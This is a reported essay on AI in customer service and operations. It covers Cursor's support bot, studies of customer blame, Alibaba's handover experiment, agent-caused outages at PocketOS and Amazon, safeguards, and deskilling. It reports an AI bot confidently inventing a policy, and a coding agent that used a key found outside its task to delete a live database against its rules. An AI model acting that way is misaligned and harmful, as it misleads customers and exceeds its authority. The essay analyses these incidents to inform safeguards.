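Cursor sells an AI-powered code editor. In April 2025, some of its users found that switching between computers logged them out. One wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", an AI system, stating that Cursor works with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Cursor had no such policy.

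Users posted the reply on Reddit, where others took it as an official announcement. Many programmers work on several machines, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Dev.ua reported that a Cursor representative corrected the mistake on Reddit three hours later and that co-founder Michael Truell then apologised. The commercial damage is hard to judge, because Fortune described a "wave of cancellations" while dev.ua mentions several users who publicly announced theirs.

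Sam's email was prompt, clear and relevant, so it would have done well on most service measures. An employee who knew the company's policies could have spotted the error in seconds, but the customer could not easily check it, and a limit on devices sounds plausible. No person approved this email before it went out, though Cursor may have been checking a sample of other emails. A Canadian tribunal has made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its chatbot misinformed about fares, but Cursor lost customers without facing any legal claim.

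### Whom customers blame for a machine's mistake

Cursor's customers blamed the company, but experiments suggest that people sometimes judge a brand less harshly when a machine made the mistake. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) ran experiments in which some people read about a company's harmful error caused by an algorithm, and others read about one caused by employees. In one experiment, participants could give part of their $1.50 payment to charity through the company at fault. They gave an average of 21 cents after an algorithm's error and 8 cents after a person's.

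Srinivasan and Abi attribute this to how much of a mind people think the algorithm has. Participants thought an algorithm was less able than an employee to intend and plan, so they blamed it less for the harm, and some of this leniency carried over to the brand. If this explanation is right, people should be less lenient when the algorithm seems more human. The experiments tested this by changing one detail at a time. Higher scores in the table mean a more favourable view of the brand.

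| What participants read about | Score after an algorithm's error | Score after a person's error |
|---|---|---|
| Investment losses, unnamed algorithm | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Investment losses, algorithm called Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive tweets, ordinary algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| Offensive tweets, algorithm that learns from data | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Bad clothing choices, no discussion with the customer | 3.82 | 3.37 |
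| Bad clothing choices, made together with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |
| Student applicants wrongly rejected on test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| Student applicants wrongly rejected on personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Faulty cars, firm promises more technological supervision | 4.71 | 4.15 |
| Faulty cars, firm promises more human supervision | 4.13 | 4.63 |

When the algorithm had a name, could learn or conversed with the customer, the brand lost its advantage but was not clearly worse off than after a human error. The result reversed, with people judging the brand more harshly, only when an algorithm had misjudged applicants' personalities or when the firm responded to an algorithm's error by promising more human supervision.

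Modern support bots usually have a name, learn from data and talk to customers. Based on these results, a firm that uses one should expect no leniency. The experiments may even overstate how forgiving people are, because participants mostly read about harm to strangers, and a customer who has lost her own money could well react differently.

Srinivasan and Abi advise firms not to publicise human supervision after an algorithm's error, which complicates the case for more supervision. But the finding comes from one experiment about defective cruise control, where the promised supervision was by managers in a factory. A service customer who asks for a person wants somebody to deal with her own case. A firm can also improve its oversight without advertising it.

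### Whether to say it is a bot

Firms have a reason to make bots seem human. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) ran a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. The drivers' response rate fell by about 11% when the voice chatbot offering them work disclosed that it was a bot, and rose when the chatbot had humanlike features such as interjections.

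These drivers were deciding whether to respond to a job offer, not making a complaint. Once something has gone wrong, seeming human can become a disadvantage, as it did for the investment firm whose algorithm was called Charles. *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that humanlike chatbots can backfire with angry customers. A firm that hides its bot may therefore get more replies in ordinary circumstances but cause more resentment when something goes wrong.

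Customers care about being able to reach a person, as well as knowing whether they are talking to one. In a survey summarised in *A clear path to a live agent grows trust in AI*, from the department store association IADS, 41% of respondents said that AI-based customer service would put them off using a company, and 53% said so if customers could not reach a person. Survey answers only roughly predict what people will do, so experiments with real waiting times are more informative.

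Kagan and colleagues ran several experiments in which participants chose between waiting for an agent who would certainly solve their problem and starting at once with a bot that might fail. If the bot failed, they would have to queue for a person anyway. Participants chose the bot less often than they would have if they had only wanted to minimise their average waiting time, even when nothing on the screen identified either option as a bot. They disliked the uncertainty and the prospect of a transfer, and a dislike of bots themselves added to this mainly when waits were long.

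A firm can therefore encourage customers to try its bot by shortening the queue for those the bot fails to help. Stating average waiting times also helped, as did telling customers when the bot could not handle a request, at least when waits were short. Kagan and colleagues estimate that such changes could save up to 19.7% of staffing costs in a moderately busy system, because more customers would try the bot first.

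### When a person takes over

The best evidence on what happens after a chatbot fails comes from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied an August 2024 experiment there that randomly assigned 647 service workers to work with or without an AI agent. Those with the agent supervised it on standardised problems, which were about 6% of all chats, and could take over at any time. A monitoring algorithm also passed chats to them when it detected a problem the agent could not solve or growing customer frustration.

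On these standardised problems, chats were 16.8% shorter for the workers who had the AI agent, and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem within seven days. But customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The next table compares chats the agent started with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
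|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Algorithm passed on a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Algorithm passed on a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |

A containment measure would count the chats that the agent finished alone as successes. If customers in all four groups were equally likely to leave a rating, those chats account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the way the agent communicated, since it seems to have solved problems about as often as people did. A closed chat was also weak evidence that the problem was solved, because 43% of all chats in the experiment, including those that people handled, led to another contact about the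 same problem within a week.

The algorithm handed technical problems to workers early, and they could usually get the conversation back on track. It tended to hand over frustrated customers late, after several useless exchanges. Workers then replied more slowly, wrote less and offered fewer solutions than when they took over other conversations, though they showed as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought these customers were already lost. When workers chose to step in themselves, they usually did so earlier and with better results.

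The estimate of −0.93 probably overstates the damage from a late takeover. Wang and colleagues matched each chat to a similar one on 12 characteristics, but they could not match on whether the customer was about to get angry, and angry customers give human workers low ratings too. The overall fall of 0.41 does not have this problem, because it comes from the random assignment of workers.

In Alibaba's experiment, workers with the AI agent had more attention to spare for the problems it could not handle, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. Across all chats, service was 3.2% faster with no measurable change in quality. A firm that looked only at these overall figures would miss the customers who were less happy. If it gave the agent a much larger share of chats, the higher ratings elsewhere might no longer offset their dissatisfaction.

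Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas also found limits to AI in a field experiment on online chats. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* covers the experiment. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, AI assistance made replies faster and improved some customers' mood, but did poorly with people who had already experienced a service failure.

Customers seem fairly willing to forgive an AI system that reaches its limits and quickly passes them to someone who can help. They may also forgive a brand for an impersonal error, such as a wrong test score, made by an automated process they don't talk to. They are less forgiving when a bot keeps them talking after it has stopped being useful, or when an algorithm misjudges someone's character. Cursor's case suggests that they are also less forgiving when a bot confidently states a false rule, though one case is thin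 evidence. None of the experiments followed customers long enough to see whether they took their business elsewhere, and at Alibaba only 17% of chats received a rating.

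## AI agents with access to live systems

AI customer service agents cause harm mainly by giving people wrong information. Companies also give AI agents access to live systems, the software and databases that customers are using, where a mistaken action can stop the business from operating. Engineers call these systems the production environment and usually keep a separate copy, the staging environment, for testing changes without affecting customers.

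A small job can cause an outage. Suppose the shop asks an agent to clear old test orders out of its staging database. The agent runs under an engineer's account, which also has access to the live database. A setting wrongly points to the live database, so the agent deletes real orders. The engineer could have made the same mistake, but she might have recognised real customers' names, and she would have worked slowly enough to stop partway. If the shop keeps its backups in the same storage as the live database, or if her account can delete them, the backups may be lost too.

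AI agents can act so fast that people have little chance to intervene. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At a steady rate, someone who took half a minute to notice and stop it would already have lost more than 12,000. A person watching the screen is weak protection against this kind of error, so the firm has to limit the damage an agent can do before it starts running.

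### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor's coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. The agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened the next day in a post on X, which the hosting company ETC Maryland reposted in full.

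The agent found login details that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, the unit in which PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, keeps a customer's data. The volume held the live database. To delete it, the agent used an access key it had found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the key to manage its web addresses, but the key also allowed its holder to delete live data, which Crane says the company did not know. Railway's system carried out the request without requiring confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

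Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were lost too. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of them because three months of bookings and new sign-ups were gone. Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payment processor, was still billing some newer clients whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

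More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The company eventually recovered all of it, according to its published response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure, and the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday according to ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), but on Monday according to *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026).

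Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said that restoring the data took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Most of the roughly two days before that were spent establishing that recovery was possible and reaching someone who could arrange it. It is unclear why this took so long. Crane's Saturday post quotes a reply that Cooper made on X soon after the deletion, but Crane later said that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out". PocketOS would have been more resilient if it had known beforehand which copies existed and whom to call.

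The company did have some controls. It kept staging separate from production, and Crane says the project's settings included explicit safety rules for the agent. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This "confession", widely quoted in news reports, is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible account of an action whether or not it is true. But the agent had instructions against destructive commands and ran one anyway. Crane concludes that written instructions are only advice to a model, and that the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits.

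ICAEW, an accountancy body, writes that Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data and could do nothing about it. Crane's own post does not mention this. The deletion took nine seconds, which would have been too little time to intervene whether or not Crane was watching.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer key. Crane wrote that every Railway key gave full access. Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed, including some that worked only for one project or one environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a key gave it more access than the work required. A key that worked only in staging would presumably have prevented this deletion. The narrower keys limit where the holder can act, but Crane also wanted limits on what the holder can do, so that a key for web addresses could not delete anything. Railway describes limits of that kind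 only for outside applications that a user has authorised.

ETC Maryland puts more of the blame on PocketOS for not keeping its own backups with another company. ETC Maryland sells hosting with off-site backups, so it has an interest in saying this, but a recent independent copy would have spared PocketOS most of the wait for Railway.

### Amazon's cost tool, December 2025

A large engineering organisation has procedures that a company like PocketOS lacks, but an agent can still cause an outage there if those procedures don't apply to the person running it. In mid-December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, use to examine their spending went down for 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error,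 not AI error’ for incident in December* attributed this account to four people familiar with the matter.

Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. Such a change would normally have required a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did not need it. A senior AWS employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

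In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters reported that a spokesperson also called the disruption brief, but Amazon did not give a duration in its rebuttal to compare with the reported 13 hours.

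In both accounts, an AI tool was involved and an engineer had more access than intended. Amazon has a fair point about scale, and the Financial Times itself noted that an AWS outage in October 2025, which took ChatGPT and other services offline, was far more severe. Amazon also called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing which of its businesses the event belonged to.

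AWS responded by training staff and making peer review mandatory for access to production.

### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

In the second episode, in early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not pay, check their accounts or see prices. Amazon attributed the outage to an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. It was one of four high-severity incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article that also summarises CNBC's reporting.

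The Financial Times and CNBC had seen internal documents from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the shop's infrastructure. Amazon published another rebuttal. The table compares the main points.

| Point in dispute | Reports based on internal documents | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of AI involvement | A "trend of incidents" over some months, with AI-assisted changes as one factor | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools |
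| AI-written code | The documents mention "Gen-AI assisted changes" | No incident involved AI-written code |
| Approval | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no new approval requirement for engineers using AI tools |
| Other measures | "Controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop | Amazon updated its internal guidance |

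Amazon says that in the one incident that involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Some of these statements are compatible. The briefing note covered several months, while Amazon's reply covered about a week. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has also made an AI-assisted change, even if the tool wrote no code. Roytburg reports, citing the Financial Times, that somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting. Amazon may have been correcting a mistake or playing down the role of AI. It has not identified the incident that involved an AI tool, so the six-hour outage may have had nothing to do with AI. Some employees gave another explanation, that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle. Amazon disputes that too.

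Later commentary left out many of these doubts. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the approval rule as fact. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, states that AI-assisted code changes caused outages in the shop and AWS. Amazon denies both claims and says the Financial Times corrected some of its first report. The approval rule and the cause of the outages are therefore allegations, although the briefing note is good evidence that a senior manager was worried about AI-assisted changes.

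Accounts agree more closely that Amazon added some checks. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers must get two reviews and document their changes before altering any of 335 critical systems. These include ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. As reported, the reset applies whether or not an engineer used AI, so Amazon could have imposed it and still truthfully denied adding a new rule for AI-assisted work.

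### Whether "user error" and "AI error" are real alternatives

Amazon blamed user error in both episodes. It argued that a badly configured role could have caused the December trouble with any tool, or with an engineer typing commands by hand. That is true, but the argument doesn't account for how often this would happen.

Suppose engineers and AI agents both make one destructive mistake in every 100,000 actions. An engineer who takes 50 actions a day will make one about every 2,000 working days, or roughly eight years. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day with the same permissions will make one every 50 days. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if the rate per action is identical, a company that gives an engineer's permissions to a much faster agent should expect more accidents, so permissions that were safe enough for the engineer may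 be too broad for the agent.

The December outage happened only because several conditions coincided. If Kiro had tried a less drastic repair, the environment would have stayed up. Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, and a second reviewer might well have refused it. Calling the outage "user error" or "AI error" singles out one of these conditions and omits the rest. The engineer's permissions were "broader than expected", which implies that someone else at Amazon expected narrower ones and that nobody had made sure the settings matched. Amazon was also encouraging the use that made such a gap more dangerous, having set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

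Amazon's description of the March incident is harder to accept. It says the cause was "unrelated to AI", yet the engineer was following an AI tool's advice. The outdated wiki could also have misled someone who read it directly, but that person might have noticed the page's age, which an AI tool's confident answer can hide.

The distinction has some use. According to Amazon, Kiro acted with the access its engineer already had. PocketOS's agent looked for a key that nobody had given it for the task, then used it to do something its instructions prohibited. That is much closer to an AI error, and a model that follows instructions more reliably would make it less often. Newer models have not ended the problem. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, published on a Russian security site, Antipov (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a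 test one and that backups saved only part of the data. A single report cannot show whether these errors are becoming rarer.

Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that these are failures of the tools agents use, since people ought to be able to delegate database work safely. Madden writes for Prisma, which sells database tools, but the argument is consistent with Railway's admission that its system deleted live data immediately, with no way to undo it.

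Whether a company attributes an outage to user error or AI error affects what it does next. It may respond to user error by retraining one engineer and leaving everyone else's permissions unchanged, or to AI error by waiting for a better model. The commentator Corey Quinn, quoted in jmason.ie's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), writes that a healthy engineering culture accepts that its AI tool contributed and explains what it is changing, while an unhealthy one blames the human. Amazon did some of both, blaming a user but also making peer review mandatory across the organisation. Whoever has the decision right over the agent's permissions should answer for the next outage, even if they have never used the agent.

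### Safeguards and the delay they add

Narrow permissions take up very little time once they are in place, although someone must first work out what the agent needs, and the agent stops and waits whenever a task falls outside those limits. The main reason to grant too much access is to avoid these interruptions. A company also has to remove other keys from places the agent can read, because in practice an agent has the permissions of every key it can find, as PocketOS discovered. Narrow permissions cannot remove the whole risk, since an agent that needs to change a live database can also damage it.

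Separate backups do not slow the agent. They take up storage, and the company can still lose whatever it recorded after the last copy. With daily backups, that is up to 24 hours of data, and 12 hours on average. With monthly backups, the average is about 15 days. *Backups*, a page in Railway's documentation, describes daily copies that are kept for six days and weekly copies that are kept for 27. If an agent corrupts some records and nobody notices for a week, the daily copies from before the damage will have expired, and the company must restore an older weekly copy.

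Railway also lets companies restore a database to a chosen moment, and charges only for the storage and data transfer involved. Turning this feature on makes a database that runs on several machines unavailable for about five seconds. The feature cannot restore a database to any moment before the first copy made after it is turned on, so a company needs to enable it before an accident happens. The restored version appears beside the original, so staff can check it before they rely on it.

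For any of this to help, the backups must be in storage that the agent's account, and any key it might find, cannot delete. A company should also know what its provider's own copies cover. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for similar help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* after accidentally deleting data inside a live database. No one in the discussion said that AI was involved. One reply was that Railway could do nothing without backups that the customer had made or switched on. Other customers therefore cannot assume that they will recover their data as PocketOS did.

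Rollback means returning a system to its state before a change. A company can keep the previous version of its software ready to reinstall, and it can delay the deletion of data. Railway already held volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but the older route that PocketOS's agent used deleted them immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both. The agent can carry on with other work during the delay, which requires little more than two extra days of storage, although it is inconvenient where the law or a customer requires prompt erasure.

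Even when deleted data can be restored, someone has to notice the deletion before the recovery window closes. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour window closes at six on Sunday evening, before most office staff are back. Rollback also cannot recall a payment or an email, or recover the sales a shop lost while its checkout was down.

Staged release limits how many customers a faulty change can reach. Suppose a shop gives a new version of its checkout to 2% of customers for an hour before giving it to the rest. If the new version fails and the shop withdraws it after that hour, 2% of customers lose the checkout for one hour. If everyone had received it at once and the repair had taken six hours, customers would have lost 300 times as much time in total. The drawback is that every sound release reaches most customers an hour late. A longer trial catches faults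 that take time to appear, but adds more delay. Staged release is meant to limit the kind of spread Amazon described after the March incident involving an AI tool, when it said its systems had let an engineering team's error have "broader impact than it should have".

A second approver usually adds the most delay, because the agent has to wait for a person. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, four of them irreversible, and each approval takes 15 minutes to arrive. Requiring approval for only those four adds an hour of waiting a day, while requiring it for all 2,000 would add 500 hours, which no firm could sustain. The firm therefore has to decide in advance which steps need approval.

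The earlier rule for when a review pays can help with that decision. Suppose one in 1,000 deletion requests would destroy live data, the loss would be $500,000, and an approver catches 60% of such mistakes. Each approval is then worth 0.001 × 0.6 × $500,000, or $300, which easily covers 15 minutes of an engineer's time. If separate backups and delayed deletion reduce the loss to $5,000, the same approval is worth $3 and probably costs more than it saves. A firm that makes its agent's actions easier to undo can therefore ask people to approve fewer of them.

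Where approval is still worthwhile, the agent must not be able to give it. Crane suggests confirmation by text message, email or another channel outside the agent's control. Prisma says its database tool now blocks the most destructive commands from AI agents until a human explicitly consents. This depends on the tool detecting that an agent is using it, and Prisma itself says that a better warning is not enough.

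An approver also needs to see what the command will affect, since "delete and recreate the environment" may be harmless in staging and disastrous in production. Even with that information, some reviewers approve without checking, and others check against the wrong information. In Amazon's March incident, an engineer was already between the AI tool and the live system. A second engineer who consulted the same outdated wiki could easily have agreed with the first.

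## Losing the staff who could do the work or notice the errors

In Amazon's March incident, an engineer followed AI advice based on an outdated wiki. Someone who knew the system well might have recognised the advice as wrong, and people mostly gain that knowledge by doing the work. When AI does the work instead, a firm can gradually lose the ability to notice the AI's errors, even if nobody leaves.

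### What happens to an operator who only watches

The classic account of this problem, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), is about industrial plants where a computer controls the process and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge points out that designers who distrust operators automate as much of the job as they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tend to be the hard ones.

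Automation also removes the practice that prepared the operator for those tasks. A practised operator can bring a process to a new setting in a few smooth moves, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. He may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from his own clumsy correction. He is therefore less prepared for emergencies, which require more skill than usual.

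Knowledge also fades, since people recall most easily what they use often and retain little of what they learn in a classroom if they never apply it. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a picture of what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

Bainbridge was writing about work in which seconds can matter. Her point about quick reactions hardly applies to a refund clerk, who can spend an hour looking something up, but her point about knowledge still applies.

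How much practice a clerk loses to automation depends on how many hard cases remain. Suppose ten clerks each handle 40 refunds a day, of which one is hard. If an AI agent takes the easy refunds and one clerk handles the rest, she sees ten hard cases a day, and her judgement may well improve. If the whole shop gets only one hard case a month, she gets almost no practice. Even with ten a day, her successor will not have handled the thousands of ordinary refunds that taught her what a normal one looks like.

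### Evidence from colonoscopy

The most direct evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported what happened after four Polish centres introduced such software.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the software. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients.

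Chance is an unlikely explanation, although the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points (the 95% confidence interval). A bigger weakness is that the study compared records from two periods rather than running a randomised experiment. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or detection may have been falling for some other reason. The result held up after statistical adjustment for other factors, but adjustment can't account for factors that nobody recorded. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026), a commentary on the use of AI in screening, also advises caution.

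Even if the fall is real, it may have happened because the doctors got used to the software directing their attention and looked less carefully without it, rather than because they forgot how to recognise an adenoma. Three months is a short time for an expert to lose a skill, and looking less carefully would probably be easier to reverse. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient under either.

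The review found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), is designed to follow doctors forward in time, which can rule out some of the alternative explanations. It compares doctors with different levels of experience and measures how often they find a polyp of at least 5 mm, as a stand-in for adenoma detection.

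A hospital also has to weigh any loss of skill against the software's benefits. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026), another review, reports that randomised trials consistently find higher detection with AI, though the Norwegian researchers note that some studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this. Suppose the software raises the detection rate by six points when it is on, but using it lowers doctors' detection rate by six points when it is off. Patients as a group then benefit if doctors use it for more than half of colonoscopies. A hospital that runs it in every room could reasonably accept the loss of skill, but one that shares it between rooms has more reason for concern.

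### Where the next experts come from

The Polish doctors had at least become experts before the software arrived. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

Beginners often learn on routine work, which is usually the easiest work to give to AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu assume in their model that automating such work shrinks the stock of human experience. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves their wages immediately but may not notice the resulting shortage of experienced staff for years.

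Suppose a firm has 40 experts, of whom four retire each year. It hires eight beginners a year, and half of them stay and become experts after ten years. If the firm stops hiring beginners, it will still have 40 experts a decade later, because earlier hires keep qualifying. After that it loses four a year. If it notices the shortage in year 12 and starts hiring again, the first new experts will be ready in year 22, two years after the last of the old ones retires.

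This assumes that the firm will still need 40 experts. AI may reduce that number or help beginners learn faster, and a firm that expects either could sensibly hire fewer beginners. But it has to predict this about ten years ahead, when the technology changes every few months.

The firm could also hire experts trained by other firms. Training a beginner who then leaves for a competitor is a poor investment, so every firm has some reason to leave the training to others. This can work well for one company, but if a whole industry relies on it, the companies will be competing for a shrinking group of experts.

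### Ford's experienced engineers

In June 2026, Ford said it had hired about 350 veteran engineers from outside the company, known internally as "gray beards", to help fix quality problems that had cost it billions of dollars. Chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, according to *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, a Bloomberg report carried by SupplyChainBrain.

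Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering at Ford, said the company had mistakenly believed that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a good vehicle. According to Assembly Magazine, he said many of the most experienced engineers had retired or left before Ford built their knowledge into its AI systems. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, those engineers had specific knowledge, which is harder to pass on than general knowledge such as the design requirements.

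The veterans now run mandatory design reviews and train younger staff, and they have reprogrammed some of the AI tools. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) describes a specialist whose team found during testing that part of a manual tailgate on a new version of the Explorer did not work. The example illustrates the specialists' work but does not show that an AI tool had missed the fault.

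Later accounts disagree about where the 350 came from. *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that Ford had laid engineers off for AI and then hired them, while GoAuto wrote that it had "brought back, hired or promoted" them. Bloomberg reported that the hiring, which Ford discussed with reporters in June 2026, took place over three years, and that many of the 350 were former employees while others came from suppliers. A later Automotive News feature, quoted in The Autopian's *Why Ford Needed ‘Graybeards’ To Fix Problems AI Couldn’t Even See*, adds that Ford also promoted people from within and recruited from other carmakers.

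The 350 are therefore best understood as specialists whom Ford hired over three years, including an unknown number of returning employees. The total is also uncertain, since Ford (2026) says it hired "roughly 300" veteran engineers, but *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a spokesperson's figure of more than 350.

Carscoops traces Ford's shortage of these engineers to a 2019 restructuring that cut 7,000 jobs and was meant to make the company less bureaucratic. Bloomberg's report does not say that Ford dismissed them to make way for AI. Companies can lose expertise without any automation. An editor's note in The Autopian describes a similar problem at Chrysler, where experienced people took unwritten knowledge with them when they left, and others changed department too often to become experts. Ford's mistake may have been to expect AI to make up for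 knowledge the company had already lost.

### Did the engineers fix Ford's quality?

Ford's quality has improved on at least one measure. JD Power (2026) surveyed new-car owners after 90 days of ownership and ranked Ford first among mass-market brands, with 152 problems per 100 vehicles. According to Ford, that was 41 fewer than the year before. The industry average fell by only 17, from 192 to 175.

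The survey covers annoyances as well as defects, and better cupholders contributed most to the industry's improvement. It cannot show whether a car will last. Ford still recalls more vehicles than any other carmaker in America. Galhotra describes recalls as a "lagging indicator", which is reasonable, since many involve vehicles designed years ago, but he could not say when the numbers would fall.

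Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said in June that spending on warranties and recalls was falling and that this was worth "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". In a statement carried by FOX 13, Ford said its warranty costs fell in 2025 and that it expected the trend to continue in 2026. In October, Morningstar's *Ford Earnings* (2026) said the company was doing a good job on the warranty costs it can control.

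Ford changed so much else at the same time that the engineers' contribution is hard to isolate. It replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, brought those departments together in 2023, and involved suppliers earlier in design. It also became more willing to delay a launch. Carscoops' *Ford Fired Two-Thirds Of The Bosses* (2026) reports Farley's statement that Ford slowed production after a troubled truck launch in 2023 to avoid passing problems on to customers. Ford now tests vehicles for the equivalent of 15 years or 225,000 miles.

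Some of the improvement may even have come from more automation. Rogelberg reports that Ford uses an AI vision system in 33 plants, with more than 1,000 cameras that check details such as hose and electrical connections and alert a worker to any fault. Ford's largest gain in the survey was in infotainment, and hardware veterans probably had little to do with it. Ford attributes that gain to better software, and it now runs hundreds of thousands of automated tests on new code.

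Ford could find out more by comparing parts that got a specialist early with parts that got one late. The Autopian expects it to take another couple of years to know whether the veterans fixed the problem.

### Counting reversed job cuts

Ford's case also shows why it is hard to count how often companies regret replacing people with AI. If asked whether Ford had rehired staff it cut because of AI, one manager could truthfully say no, since the 2019 cuts had another purpose. Another might say yes, thinking of the returning engineers and the disappointing AI tools.

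Robert Half, Careerminds and SHL have all published surveys on reversed AI job cuts. Robert Half recruits staff, Careerminds sells support to companies making redundancies, and SHL sells tests for choosing employees, so each has a commercial interest in how companies hire and fire. Their percentages are not directly comparable, because the results depend heavily on who was surveyed and what counted as a reversal.

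Suppose that, of 1,000 employers, 400 have cut jobs for any reason and 200 of those name AI as a reason. Of those 200, 60 have since refilled at least one job, and 15 have refilled more than half. A survey could accurately report that 6% of all employers, 15% of those that cut jobs, or 30% of those that cut jobs because of AI have reversed course. If it counted only employers that refilled more than half of the jobs, the last figure would be 7.5%. The first three figures count an employer that cut 500 jobs and refilled one as a reversal, so they don't measure how many jobs came back. Asking employers about regret or plans to rehire would produce different numbers.

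How soon a company changes its mind also matters. Commonwealth Bank reversed its cuts within weeks, while employees could still keep their jobs, but Ford spent three years assembling its specialists.

### When an old skill is worth keeping

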